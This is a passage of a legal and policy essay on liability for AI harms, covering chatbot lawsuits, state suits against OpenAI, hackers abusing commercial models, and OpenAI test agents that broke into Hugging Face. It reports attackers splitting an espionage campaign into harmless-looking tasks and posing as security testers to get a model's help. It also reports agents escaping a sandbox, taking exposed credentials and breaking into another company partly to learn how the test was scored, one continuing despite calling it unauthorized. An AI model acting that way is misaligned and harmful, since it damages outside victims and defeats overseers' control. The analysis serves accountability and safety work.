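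Whichever is right, the woman got results quickly. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that a judge kept the account blocked and ordered OpenAI to give her lawyers the man's chat logs by April 17, about a week after she sued. A court can act this fast when the account is known and closing it costs the company almost nothing.

It is also fairer to hold a developer liable when it knew a particular user was dangerous than when it knew only that some users were. The Supreme Court drew a similar line in *Taamneh*. That case concerned a different law, but the same reasoning would favour a developer that had no warning about a user over one that ignored a victim's report.

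### Florida's suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026. The attorney general called it the first case of its kind by a state. The ten counts include unfair and deceptive trade practices, negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance (harm to the health or safety of the whole community). Florida alleges that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe for teenagers and reliable enough for medical questions while knowing it was neither. The state wants to hold Altman personally liable, partly because he allegedly rushed out the GPT-4o model in 2024 without enough safety review.

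The state is seeking damages and civil penalties of up to $10,000 per wilful violation. It also wants court orders barring OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks and from collecting the data of children under 13 without a parent's consent.

The court orders could matter more than the penalties. Florida alleges that tens of thousands of its residents under 13 use ChatGPT. If a court found one wilful violation for each of 20,000 children and imposed the maximum penalty, OpenAI would owe $200 million, or about 0.02% of its value.

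An attorney general's case differs from a family's mainly in what the state must prove. For its deception claim, Florida has to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead a reasonable consumer to that consumer's detriment. It does not have to show that ChatGPT caused any particular death, so it avoids the 29% problem. Florida can also seek changes that protect every resident, whereas a family may reasonably accept a private settlement that changes nothing for anyone else. But the state, rather than the family, decides what to ask for and when to settle, and it may keep the money.

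Florida filed its own suit less than two years after Garcia's, while the first case under Texas's face-data law took more than a decade. Private suits seem to have helped again. Florida's complaint quotes chat logs from the cases of Raine, the Florida State widow and others, and a private law firm, Keller Postman, signed it alongside the state's lawyers.

On October 14, 2026, eight more states sued OpenAI: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found long identical passages in the complaints, which came from the same outside lawyers. The main charge is again that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety. Because the states filed separately, nine state courts, including Florida's, could now reach different answers to much the same questions. California also sued OpenAI in November,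 over a break-in by the company's AI agents.

### Did lawsuits change the products?

Chatbot companies made several safety changes after families began to sue, but they were under pressure from other directions at the same time.

| Date | Lawsuits, officials and lawmakers | Product changes |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character Technologies | Character.AI announces a pop-up directing users at risk to a crisis line |
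| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue Character Technologies | Character.AI introduces a separate model for teenagers |
| April 2025 | Garcia's case awaits a ruling | OpenAI withdraws an update that made GPT-4o too flattering |
| August 2025 | 44 attorneys general warn AI companies about harm to children; the Raines sue OpenAI the next day | OpenAI replaces GPT-4o before the Raines sue, then restores it for paying users |
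| September 2025 | The Federal Trade Commission questions seven companies about chatbots and children; Garcia and Adam Raine's father testify in the Senate | OpenAI introduces parental controls |
| October 2025 | California enacts a law on companion chatbots; US senators propose keeping minors off them | Character.AI announces an end to open-ended chats for under-18s |
| November 2025 | Seven more plaintiffs sue OpenAI | Character.AI's ban takes effect |
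| January and February 2026 | Garcia settles; a court joins the suits against OpenAI | OpenAI starts estimating users' ages and removes GPT-4o from ChatGPT |

The best evidence that lawsuits mattered is that Character Technologies announced changes in October 2024, on the day Garcia's suit became public and before any federal inquiry or Senate hearing had begun. But the suit also brought heavy news coverage, and a newspaper interview with Garcia might have had a similar effect without any prospect of damages.

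By September 2025, it is impossible to separate the effect of lawsuits on chatbot companies from the effect of other pressures. OpenAI promised parental controls a week after the Raines sued. A week is too short to build them, so the company had probably already started, and the suit may only have sped up the work. Character Technologies announced its ban on open-ended chats for minors a day after senators introduced a bill, but it also faced three new lawsuits over children aged 13 and 14. That autumn Congress was also considering the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products under federal law.

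The timing of GPT-4o's removal does not show that lawsuits caused it. Many of the plaintiffs blame this model, and OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT three months after the November lawsuits. However, OpenAI had first tried to replace it in early August 2025, before any family had sued the company, and brought it back within days because users complained. When OpenAI finally withdrew the model, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

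Researchers compared aircraft that were exposed to lawsuits with similar ones that were not, but they cannot do the same with chatbots. All the large companies read the same news, feared the same proposed laws and could see that they might be sued next, so even a company that no family had sued had reason to change its product. Companies also released new models every few months for commercial reasons, so a change in a chatbot may have had nothing to do with lawsuits.

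Product changes also do not show that fewer people were harmed. Mathias Habib's conversations with ChatGPT became dangerous in early 2026, after OpenAI had introduced parental controls. His father alleges that ChatGPT drew him into discussions of suffering and death, failed to end the conversation when he asked whether he should kill himself, and helped him schedule posts to appear after his death. If the allegations are true, the new safeguards did not work for him. The controls work only if parents link their account to their child's, and Habib's father told the San Francisco Focal that the family had not been worried.

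The lawsuits probably made companies, especially Character Technologies, act sooner. That is weaker evidence than the figures on Texas oil wells, and there is no reliable count of deaths to accompany it.

### New Jersey's strict liability bill

Legislators, rather than courts, could decide whether chatbots are products or services. New Jersey's Assembly Bill A5607, introduced on October 5, 2026, would classify chatbots as consumer products and require providers to ensure that they do not injure users. A provider would be liable even if it had taken all reasonable care. *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026) reports that the bill covers general-purpose and customer service chatbots as well as companions, and applies to distributors as well as developers.

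Injured users could sue for their actual losses and legal costs. Companies that break the bill's specific requirements, including limits on how they use and keep chat logs, could face a penalty of $5,000 per violation. The bill passed its first committee on October 19 by five votes to one, with one abstention, and was still before the Assembly's Appropriations Committee in mid-November. According to *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products*, by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), supporters describe the bill as based on a model bill by three advocacy groups, including EPIC.

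Under strict liability, a family would not have to identify a precaution that OpenAI missed, when OpenAI holds most of the evidence about possible precautions. Ross Barnes, an AI consultant whom Giella interviewed, expects companies to build one product that meets the strictest state's standard instead of 50 versions. If they do, New Jersey's law would also protect people in other states.

Under the bill, families would still have to prove that the chatbot caused the injury, which is their hardest problem. The bill's duty protects users, so it may not help people who weren't users, such as Soelberg's mother or the victims at Florida State. Its general two-year limit on keeping chat logs is a sensible protection for privacy, but the best evidence could be deleted before a case comes to light.

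The most serious objection to strict liability is that a developer would pay for the harm its chatbot does to people in distress but earn almost nothing from the good. Suppose that in a year a carefully designed chatbot prevents 30 suicides by keeping people talking until they get help, and contributes to 10 others. If a court awards $5 million for each of the 10, the developer can save $50 million by ending every conversation that mentions despair, but 20 more people would die. Under negligence, a developer that handled those conversations with reasonable care would owe nothing and could continue them.

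Nobody knows whether chatbots cause more suicides than they prevent. If they do, that favours strict liability, but the possibility that they prevent more is a reason to prefer a rule based on how well the company handled the conversation. Another New Jersey bill, A5090, comes closer to such a rule. It would fine generative AI companies $20,000 for each failure to prevent certain kinds of harmful conduct, including offences involving children, but would excuse companies that had made reasonable efforts.

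Opponents of the AI LEAD Act warn that uncertain liability could keep start-ups out of the market, and A5607 adds to that concern because it covers distributors. A small insurance broker might pay $1,000 a year for a chatbot on its website. The broker cannot inspect or retrain the underlying model, so it could do little about the risk except remove the chatbot. Limiting strict liability to the companies that design the models would avoid this problem, and those companies are also the most able to pay.

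## Hackers abroad who use commercial AI models

The families suing OpenAI know which chatbot was involved and can ask for its logs, but a company that loses its files to a hacker often doesn't know who he is or whether he used AI. If he lives in Iran or China, an American court can do little to him. The developer of a commercial model can see his account and close it in minutes, so a duty on developers might replace penalties that never reach him. How well that would work depends largely on whether the hacker opened the account himself or stole somebody else's.

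### Microsoft's suit against Storm-2139

Software that uses an AI service identifies itself with an API key, which works like a password and identifies the account to bill. Customers sometimes publish their keys by accident, for example in code they share online. A network that Microsoft calls Storm-2139 collected exposed customer logins, used them to enter the accounts, and resold the access with instructions for getting around the safeguards. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), some members wrote tools, others adapted and sold them, and the buyers mostly made sexual images, often of celebrities.

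Microsoft discovered the abuse in July 2024 and cut off the access, according to teiss' *Microsoft sues cybercriminals for breaching Azure OpenAI platform*. In December it sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. The court kept the complaint secret until January and let Microsoft seize a website the network depended on. The site's address ended in .net, and the company that manages .net names is based in Virginia, which probably explains how the court could take the site from people abroad.

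The seizure also gave Microsoft information about the group. Once the case became public, members speculated online about which of them Microsoft had identified, and some posted personal details of its lawyers. Others wrote to the lawyers to blame fellow members. In February 2025, two months after suing, Microsoft named four defendants: Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom, Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam. It had also identified people in Illinois and Florida but withheld their names to protect possible criminal investigations. It was preparing to refer cases to the police in several countries.

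Microsoft got a quicker result than the European regulators got against Clearview because it asked the court for a website within its reach. Damages from a programmer in Iran would have been almost impossible to collect. The members' messages show that they feared exposure but not that they stopped, though Microsoft described their reaction as a sign of deterrence. The celebrities in the pictures could not easily have brought this case themselves, because Microsoft held the account records.

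### A spying campaign that Anthropic stopped

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, detected a group using Claude to break into computer networks. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the Chinese state sponsored the group. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

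The group got Claude to help by posing as security firms testing their clients' defences and by splitting each attack into small technical jobs that looked legitimate one at a time. Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. (No human attacker directed the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026.) Anthropic noticed the campaign because the activity went on for so long. At its peak the group sent several requests a second, which no person could do by hand.

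Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the operation and banned accounts as it found them. It also told the authorities and warned affected organizations. It said the deception had worked long enough to get the campaign started, but not how long the campaign had been running before September.

Banning the group's accounts could not remove it from networks it had already entered. Anthropic found signs that the group had passed its access to other teams, who could keep using it without Claude. The warning probably helped the organizations already breached more than the bans did.

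Stolen keys make a ban even harder, because the account belongs to an innocent customer. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a French-speaking activist who ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, mixing the requests with those of the keys' owners. Working alone, the activist targeted 42 organizations, including European political parties and media outlets, and broke into at least 14. In another case, criminals stole a key from one victim and used it for about three weeks to attack others.

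Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examines 832 of the accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic can count only the hackers it caught, and it chose which cases to describe. The figures therefore show that a developer can find some attackers, but not what share of them it finds.

### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

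On November 3, 2026, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that the country could soon face an unprecedented rise in cyber incidents, though experts had not yet seen attackers exploit more weaknesses (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the agency reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

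The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a public notice of December 5, similarly describes AI-enabled campaigns since at least October against government, law enforcement and other critical services around the world. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that the bureau identified no culprits and announced no arrests. Earlier that week, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

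The FBI gave no count of incidents, and "a marked rise" is not a measurement, so the size of the increase is unclear. The NCSC also notes that the automated tools are easy to detect, so organizations may be noticing more of the attacks against them. The warnings are good evidence that such attacks are happening in both countries, but weaker evidence of how fast they are increasing.

The NCSC attributes the falling cost of attacks largely to free hacking software used with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Like Storm-2139, these resellers sell access through stolen API keys, and the trade has grown since Microsoft sued. Criminals now search apps, websites and shared code for exposed keys, and brokers pass them to resellers, who use each key until it runs out. Some resellers also cheat their customers. One group that advertised cheap access to Claude secretly supplied a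 different model and stole the customers' logins.

### Identity checks, monitoring, bans and reports

Anthropic has begun to check the identity of some users. According to its *Identity verification on Claude*, they should have a government photo ID and a camera ready. An outside firm, Persona, does the checking. This makes it harder for a banned user to come back under a new name, but honest users give up privacy. Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback* lists the document's ID number, date of birth and photograph among the data collected. A thief could misuse this data for years, and a dissident who needs to stay anonymous may have to stop using the service.

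The checks also miss anyone who uses a stolen key, because the key's owner has already passed them. Determined criminals can also get past the checks. Anthropic found one group that used automation to complete the identity steps on financial exchanges and online marketplaces, then stockpiled the verified accounts. It also tricked people into completing genuine checks and then took over their sessions.

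Monitoring works against both kinds of hacker because it depends on what an account does, not who opened it. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes Anthropic's claim that operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. At their peak, the accounts held nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or more than 800 each on average, which few ordinary customers come close to.

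A hacker who works at a normal pace is harder to pick out. Suppose a service has 10 million users and 100 of them are hackers. Its software flags 90 of the hackers and wrongly flags one in every thousand of the other users. That is about 10,000 innocent people, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged accounts belongs to a hacker. If the developer bans every flagged account, it cuts off thousands of paying customers. If it investigates first, its staff will read private conversations, some about illnesses or legal disputes.

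People who defend networks for a living are the most likely to be flagged by mistake. Security testers break into their clients' systems, with permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do. Their requests look much like a hacker's, which is why the Chinese group posed as testers. A developer that refused all such work would leave defenders worse off while attackers turned to open models. It could instead ask testers to prove who they are and that the client agreed. Some developers already run trusted access programmes for restricted models, though criminals have tried to get in through these too.

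A ban does little harm if the developer is right about the abuse, but a mistaken one can ruin a small business. A company whose customer service depends on a model needs a fast appeal, just as an honest merchant does when a bank closes its account. If a hacker is using a stolen API key, the developer can stop the hacker by replacing the key, without closing the owner's account.

Reports to victims seem to be the most neglected of these measures. A developer that finds stolen files in a hacker's session may be the first to know that a company has been breached. Reports to the police need more care, because a false one could put an innocent security tester under investigation, so a person should review the evidence before the developer sends one.

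### Public weights and foreign developers

All of these measures rely on the developer running the model on its own computers. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. If a developer publishes the weights, as with the downloadable voice-cloning and image models, it has no accounts to ban or logs to check, and it cannot take the files back or stop users from removing the safeguards.

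Removing an attack tool after its release does little to stop people from installing it, as the case of one free tool shows. The tool is ordinary software, not a model, but people copy both in the same way. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports that the tool came out in July 2026 and that hackers were misusing it within weeks. The code-sharing site GitHub took it down on October 8. By late November, a search of the internet had found 8,427 exposed installations, 90% of which first appeared after the takedown. Some belong to researchers, so this is not a count of attackers.

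A developer abroad may ignore a foreign court that asks for its account records and logs, unless a law has made it appoint a legal representative in the court's country. Foreign services can also hide users from an American developer. Anthropic alleges, according to CyberScoop, that the Chinese developers Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded their customers' requests to Claude and returned the answers as their own. Anthropic could see those requests but had no direct relationship with the people who wrote them.

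Strict duties on American developers might therefore do little more than move hackers to other models. This has probably already happened for the simplest attacks, since the NCSC found attackers using open models against known weaknesses. For harder attacks, criminals still seem to value the strongest models highly. One group attacked about 30 AI companies in four days and tried, without success, more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. Anthropic also found almost no misuse of its most capable models, which it said had extra safeguards. Duties to check and monitor users are most useful for frontier systems, and they stay useful only until an open model catches up.

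### Who should pay a hacked company

Suppose a hacker abroad uses a stolen access key to run a commercial AI model. The model finds a flaw in the booking software used by a chain of dental clinics. The vendor fixed the flaw a month earlier, but the clinics have not installed the update. The hacker uses the flaw to copy the clinics' patient records, and the chain loses $2 million.

The hacker should pay, but he almost certainly won't. The police may catch him one day if he travels, but he may have spent the money by then.

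The software vendor has a good defence here, because it found the flaw and supplied a fix. Its defence would be weak if it had known about the flaw and left it open, or if the hacker had got in through the vendor's own systems. In one breach that Anthropic describes, criminals broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The provider was much better placed to prevent the loss, because those customers could not inspect its security.

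The clinics could have prevented their losses for very little money. The NCSC believes that good security practice would stop nearly all the attacks it has seen in this wave, and its *Cyber chief* blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organizations exposed. Full compensation from someone else would make organizations even less careful, much as the right to sue seems to have done with aircraft owners.

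Suppose the clinics face a 5% chance each year of losing $2 million, an expected loss of $100,000 a year. Spending $30,000 a year on basic security would cut the chance to 1% and the expected loss by $80,000. If another company had to reimburse the whole loss, the security would save the clinics nothing, so they would not buy it. If the company reimbursed half, the security would still save them $40,000, so they would buy it. In this example, the clinics buy the security as long as they bear more than 37.5% of the loss.

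The patients are in a different position because they had no say over when the clinics updated their software. They should be able to recover their full losses from the clinics, regardless of how much the clinics collect from anyone else.

The model developer should pay a share if it failed to take a reasonable precaution, such as acting on a report that the key was stolen. But the clinics would first have to learn that the hacker had used the developer's model. The developer may be the only party that knows, and warning the clinics would give them evidence against it. A legal duty to notify victims would remove the option of staying silent. The duty would be easier to accept if courts did not treat the warning itself as an admission of fault.

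### Whether the hacker's crime breaks the chain of causation

Even a careless developer can argue that it did not legally cause the loss. The hacker is an adult who chose to commit a crime, and courts have often held that an intervening crime or suicide breaks the causal link. A hardware shop is not responsible for a burglary committed with a crowbar it sold. A general-purpose model has far more lawful uses than a crowbar, and its developer never meets the clinics the hacker attacks or chooses them as targets.

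The usual reply is that a crime does not break the chain of causation if the risk of that crime is what made the conduct careless. If a hotel leaves its master keys on the front desk and a thief empties the rooms, the hotel can't escape liability by blaming the thief. Security on an AI service exists largely to keep criminals from misusing it, so a developer that neglects it is more like the hotel than the shop that sells a crowbar. The crowbar comparison also fails because the shop has no control after the sale, while the developer's own computers carry out every step the model takes, which in the 2025 campaign was most of the work.

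Developers should not be liable merely because they could foresee hackers in general, though, or they would have to pay for every crime that gets past a careful system. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) goes further than most and proposes criminal offences for developers that would need no proof of fault, limited to public harm and systemic risks. He is concerned with AI agents that commit crimes nobody clearly intended. A hacker who picks his targets is clearly responsible, so the remaining problem is finding someone who can be made to pay. A criminal fine on the developer would not help the clinics, because the money would go to the state.

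The developer can also argue that the hacker would have succeeded anyway with an open model, so the developer's carelessness made no difference. This defence may often work better than the first. It is quite likely to be true if the attack exploited a known flaw with a published fix, but it is much weaker if the attack required abilities that no open model had at the time.

The case against the developer is clearest when it knew that a particular account was being misused, as in the stalking suit against OpenAI. If a customer reports a stolen key and the developer leaves the key working for three weeks, it should pay part of what the thief's victims lost in that time.

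## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, without anyone telling them to. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computers when the agents got out of the test, and they spent about two and a half days on the break-in. Unlike the hackers who stole API keys, whom no court could reach, OpenAI is known, wealthy and based in California. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether the law should make a developer pay for harm it did not intend, and how much anyone should have to prove against it.

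### Escape from a hacking test

The test, called ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a weakness and asks it to use that weakness to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI ran the test without some of the safeguards used in its public products, to measure the models' full ability. It confined each agent to a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that was not supposed to reach the internet. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident came from those 198.

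The agents were supposed to work separately, but they left one another messages on a service that supplied software and that they could all reach. They also got onto the internet through this service and collected login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed. They used these credentials, together with previously unknown software flaws, to get into Hugging Face's servers.

METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study the risks of AI, examined about 1,300 records of what the agents did and how they reasoned. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack. Their most common reason for joining was to learn how the test was scored. They had already worked out how to produce the answers without solving the tasks, but they expected the scoring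 software to reject answers obtained that way. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how answers were obtained, so the break-in could not have raised their scores.

METR and Redwood took no payment from OpenAI, but their agreement covered only the agents' behaviour, and nearly all their data came from July 7 to 13. They did not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, so most of what the public knows about OpenAI's mistakes comes from OpenAI. Its admissions are probably reliable, since they help anyone who sues it, but its assurances that the damage was limited deserve more caution.

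### Harm and missed warnings

OpenAI found that the agents had run their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, obtained credentials for Hugging Face's internal systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an investigation of more than 17,000 recorded actions and advises users to replace their access tokens as a precaution. The agents also took over an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal and stored stolen material in someone's account at another company. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data.

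Whether OpenAI was careless depends largely on what it knew before the attack:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent leaves a note for other agents on the shared service | Nothing at the time |
| Late May | Agents reach the internet without permission | An internal team notices, but the leaders handling the July incident don't grasp what the messages mean |
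| June 27 | A security tool flags odd network activity, and responders trace it to the ExploitGym test | The staff on call advise that the test need not stop |
| July 4–5 | The agents overload the shared service, and responders find that someone has taken administrator control of it | It takes the service offline, repairs it and resumes testing on July 7 |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board | It does not notice |
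| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | It does not notice |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face discloses a break-in | It asks, as a customer, whether its own data is safe |
| July 19–21 | A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents | It stops the tests, tells Hugging Face and makes the incident public |

OpenAI also had software that searches a model's recorded reasoning for signs of misconduct, and used it on many training runs but not on this test. The company later calculated that the current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in, but it had improved that version after studying the incident. Even without hindsight, responders knew by the time of the June 27 alert that agents in a hacking test were passing messages and probing the network around them.

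The precaution also looks cheap. If monitoring the test had cost $200,000 and cut the chance of a $20 million break-in from 10% to 2%, it would have prevented $1.6 million of expected harm, eight times its cost. These figures are invented, but monitoring would have been worth the cost unless the real ones were very different.

OpenAI has some defences. It had tested the sandbox, and the agents escaped through flaws that nobody knew about. Hugging Face's own software had flaws too, and some of its users had left their credentials in public. But OpenAI cannot use the argument that helps a developer most when a criminal misuses its model, which is that another person's crime broke the chain of causation.

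### What OpenAI changed

By July 23, OpenAI had shut down work with the family of models responsible, apart from one little-used version that it found later. It now requires monitoring of a model's reasoning in all training and testing with tools if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. When the monitoring system raises its most severe kind of alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. If this rule had applied to the June 27 alert, the test would probably have stopped two weeks before the break-in.

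The company also built stronger barriers between its experiments and the internet and began training models to stop when a task appears impossible. In late August, its largest planned training run was still on hold.

Nobody had yet sued, so these changes cannot have been a response to a lawsuit. Several states demanded an explanation in a letter sent from the Iowa Attorney General's office (2026) on August 4. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's office, in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, counted 15 states in the group. The Alabama Attorney General's office (2026) announced a subpoena on August 24, two days before OpenAI published its full account. But OpenAI had started to act in July, and it had its own reasons to do so. The agents had also gained administrator control of one of its research clusters, so better containment protected OpenAI as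 well as everyone else. Nobody outside the company has measured whether the new rules work.

### California's suit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack in San Francisco on November 16, 2026. Florida and eight other states were already suing the company over harm to ChatGPT users. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) also mentions a suit in which British Columbia alleges that OpenAI failed to report violent activity on ChatGPT by a person who later carried out a school shooting.

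The first claim in the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is public nuisance, which Florida also alleges. A public body can use this claim to end a danger without proving what any one victim lost. California argues that testing dangerous models without proper containment threatens everyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet. The claim has some precedent in a 2017 ruling, in which a California appeals court held three companies responsible for lead paint in older homes because they had promoted it for indoor use while knowing it was dangerous. The ruling helps explain why the state stresses that OpenAI "knowingly" developed models without adequate safeguards.

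However, old paint stays on the wall, whereas OpenAI can argue that it has already fixed its tests. California responds that the Hugging Face attack was not isolated. It alleges that OpenAI's agents also attacked databases of widely used code, public information websites and foreign government databases holding health information, and that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These incidents were not necessarily all break-ins, since an agent that reaches the internet without permission may do no damage there.

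California's second claim is that OpenAI deceived the public, in violation of the state's unfair competition law. OpenAI had said that it tested models in secure environments with robust monitoring. California alleges that the company broke its own policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. For this claim, the state has to show only that OpenAI misled people about containing its agents, not that it had a legal duty to contain them. The evidence would be in OpenAI's internal records, and California complains that the company answered its subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has cooperated constructively.

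*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits from them. The state also seeks civil penalties, which the unfair competition law caps at $2,500 per violation. OpenAI would owe $200,000 if a court counted each of 80 losses of control as a violation, a negligible amount for a company worth more than $850 billion, but $2.5 billion if it counted each of a million misled customers. The profits are just as hard to measure, because OpenAI never sold the model that led the attack. A court might look instead at what OpenAI saved by not monitoring its tests, which could be small. The order to change its practices is therefore the part of the suit most likely to matter.

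OpenAI's main reply is that California has singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. This is partly supported by Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which reports that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing. But a company can still be liable for a failure that is common in its industry. In a 1932 American case, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm that a radio would have warned them about. Few tugs carried radios then, but the court held the owners liable because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

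The reply also helps California in one way, because such escapes become easier to foresee as more labs report them. It works better as an argument about remedies, since an order against OpenAI would not bind Anthropic, Meta or Google, whereas a rule for all developers would. Three weeks after California sued, the case still appeared to be at its first stage.

### Why the victim did not sue

Hugging Face has not sued OpenAI. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, has instead publicly asked OpenAI to release the full records of what its agents did and to commit $100 million of computing power to building defences, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. TechSpot describes the request for records as a call for "radical transparency", so that any researcher could study the incident without relying on OpenAI's summary. OpenAI did give METR and Redwood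 the 1,300 records they examined, much less than Delangue asked for.

This was probably a sensible choice. If the break-in cost Hugging Face $3 million in staff time and repairs, a court could award that sum after several years, but would not normally order OpenAI to pay for defences that protect other companies. Hugging Face also depends on AI developers using its platform, and OpenAI is one of its customers. The smaller victims had even less to gain. The owner of the application on Modal might have lost a few days' work, and compensation for that would not cover a lawyer's fees.

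In late September, LASST, a public interest law group, sued OpenAI, arguing that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group wants a court to stop the agents from hacking again. OpenAI calls the suit meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). An advocacy group usually has to show that the conduct it is suing over harmed the group itself, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

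That left enforcement to the state. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's office explained its involvement by saying that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's unsafe experiments. A state is well suited to such a case because the main danger is to people the agents have not yet attacked, who have no legal claim. The state can also issue subpoenas, though by its own account they have not helped much so far.

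### Hacking without a hacker

If an OpenAI employee had done what the agents did, prosecutors would have a simple case. Hacking laws are mostly about intent. Britain's Computer Misuse Act of 1990 makes it an offence to intentionally access a computer when you know you don't have permission. The law firm Mishcon de Reya thinks the Act works less well if OpenAI was careless or reckless in building and containing the system. The firm raises the possibility of a new offence of negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can do real damage.

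The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, has the same difficulty, since its offences generally require someone to have accessed a computer intentionally. Victims can sue under it for their losses, but not over the negligent design of software. Hugging Face would do better with an ordinary negligence claim.

The agents' records contain what looks very much like intent. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack on Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and continued anyway. Other agents refused to take part, calling the attack unethical in their reasoning. If a human employee had written these notes in emails, a jury would need little else to find intent. But nobody can prosecute an agent, and the law has no settled way to treat its reasoning as the company's. OpenAI's staff, who could face charges, did not learn about the attack until a week after it ended.

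Recklessness is the more plausible charge, since the staff on call chose not to stop the test on June 27. A prosecutor would have to show that they saw a real risk to outsiders and accepted it. When they made that choice, they had evidence of misconduct inside OpenAI's own network, which does not by itself show that they saw a risk of an attack on another company.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, have introduced a bill to close this gap. According to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026), the bill would make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents. In the House, Representative Lori Trahan has drafted a separate bill, the CLAIM Act.

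Whether a law names both developers and operators makes no difference in the Hugging Face case, where OpenAI was both. It would matter a great deal in a case like the 2025 spying campaign, in which a Chinese group operated the agents and Anthropic had developed the model. If the law required no fault, Anthropic could be guilty of a crime that it discovered, stopped and reported, and a developer in that position would have a strong reason not to look for misuse. If the law required intent, it would add little to existing statutes. A workable version would have to fall in between, for example by covering developers that ignored clear signs that their agents were escaping.

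Civil liability raises the same question of fault with less at stake, since the company risks only money.

### Negligence, strict liability or contract

Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor who wrote with van der Merwe about tort law and frontier AI, defends negligence as the standard for liability. Gabriel Weil would hold developers strictly liable and add punitive damages for disasters too large to compensate. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, would rely more on contracts.

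Negligence law suits the Hugging Face incident well. A court could find under existing doctrine that OpenAI should have stopped the test in June or run its monitoring software. A developer that had done both would owe nothing, so every developer has a reason to do both.

Shavell showed that negligence also gives judgment-proof firms, which can't pay for all the harm they might cause, more reason to take care than strict liability does. But sometimes neither rule gives them enough reason. If a company worth $850 billion has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, society's expected loss is $100 million, but the company's is only $8.5 million. Under either rule, the company would skip a $20 million precaution that halved the risk, even though the precaution would prevent $50 million of expected harm.

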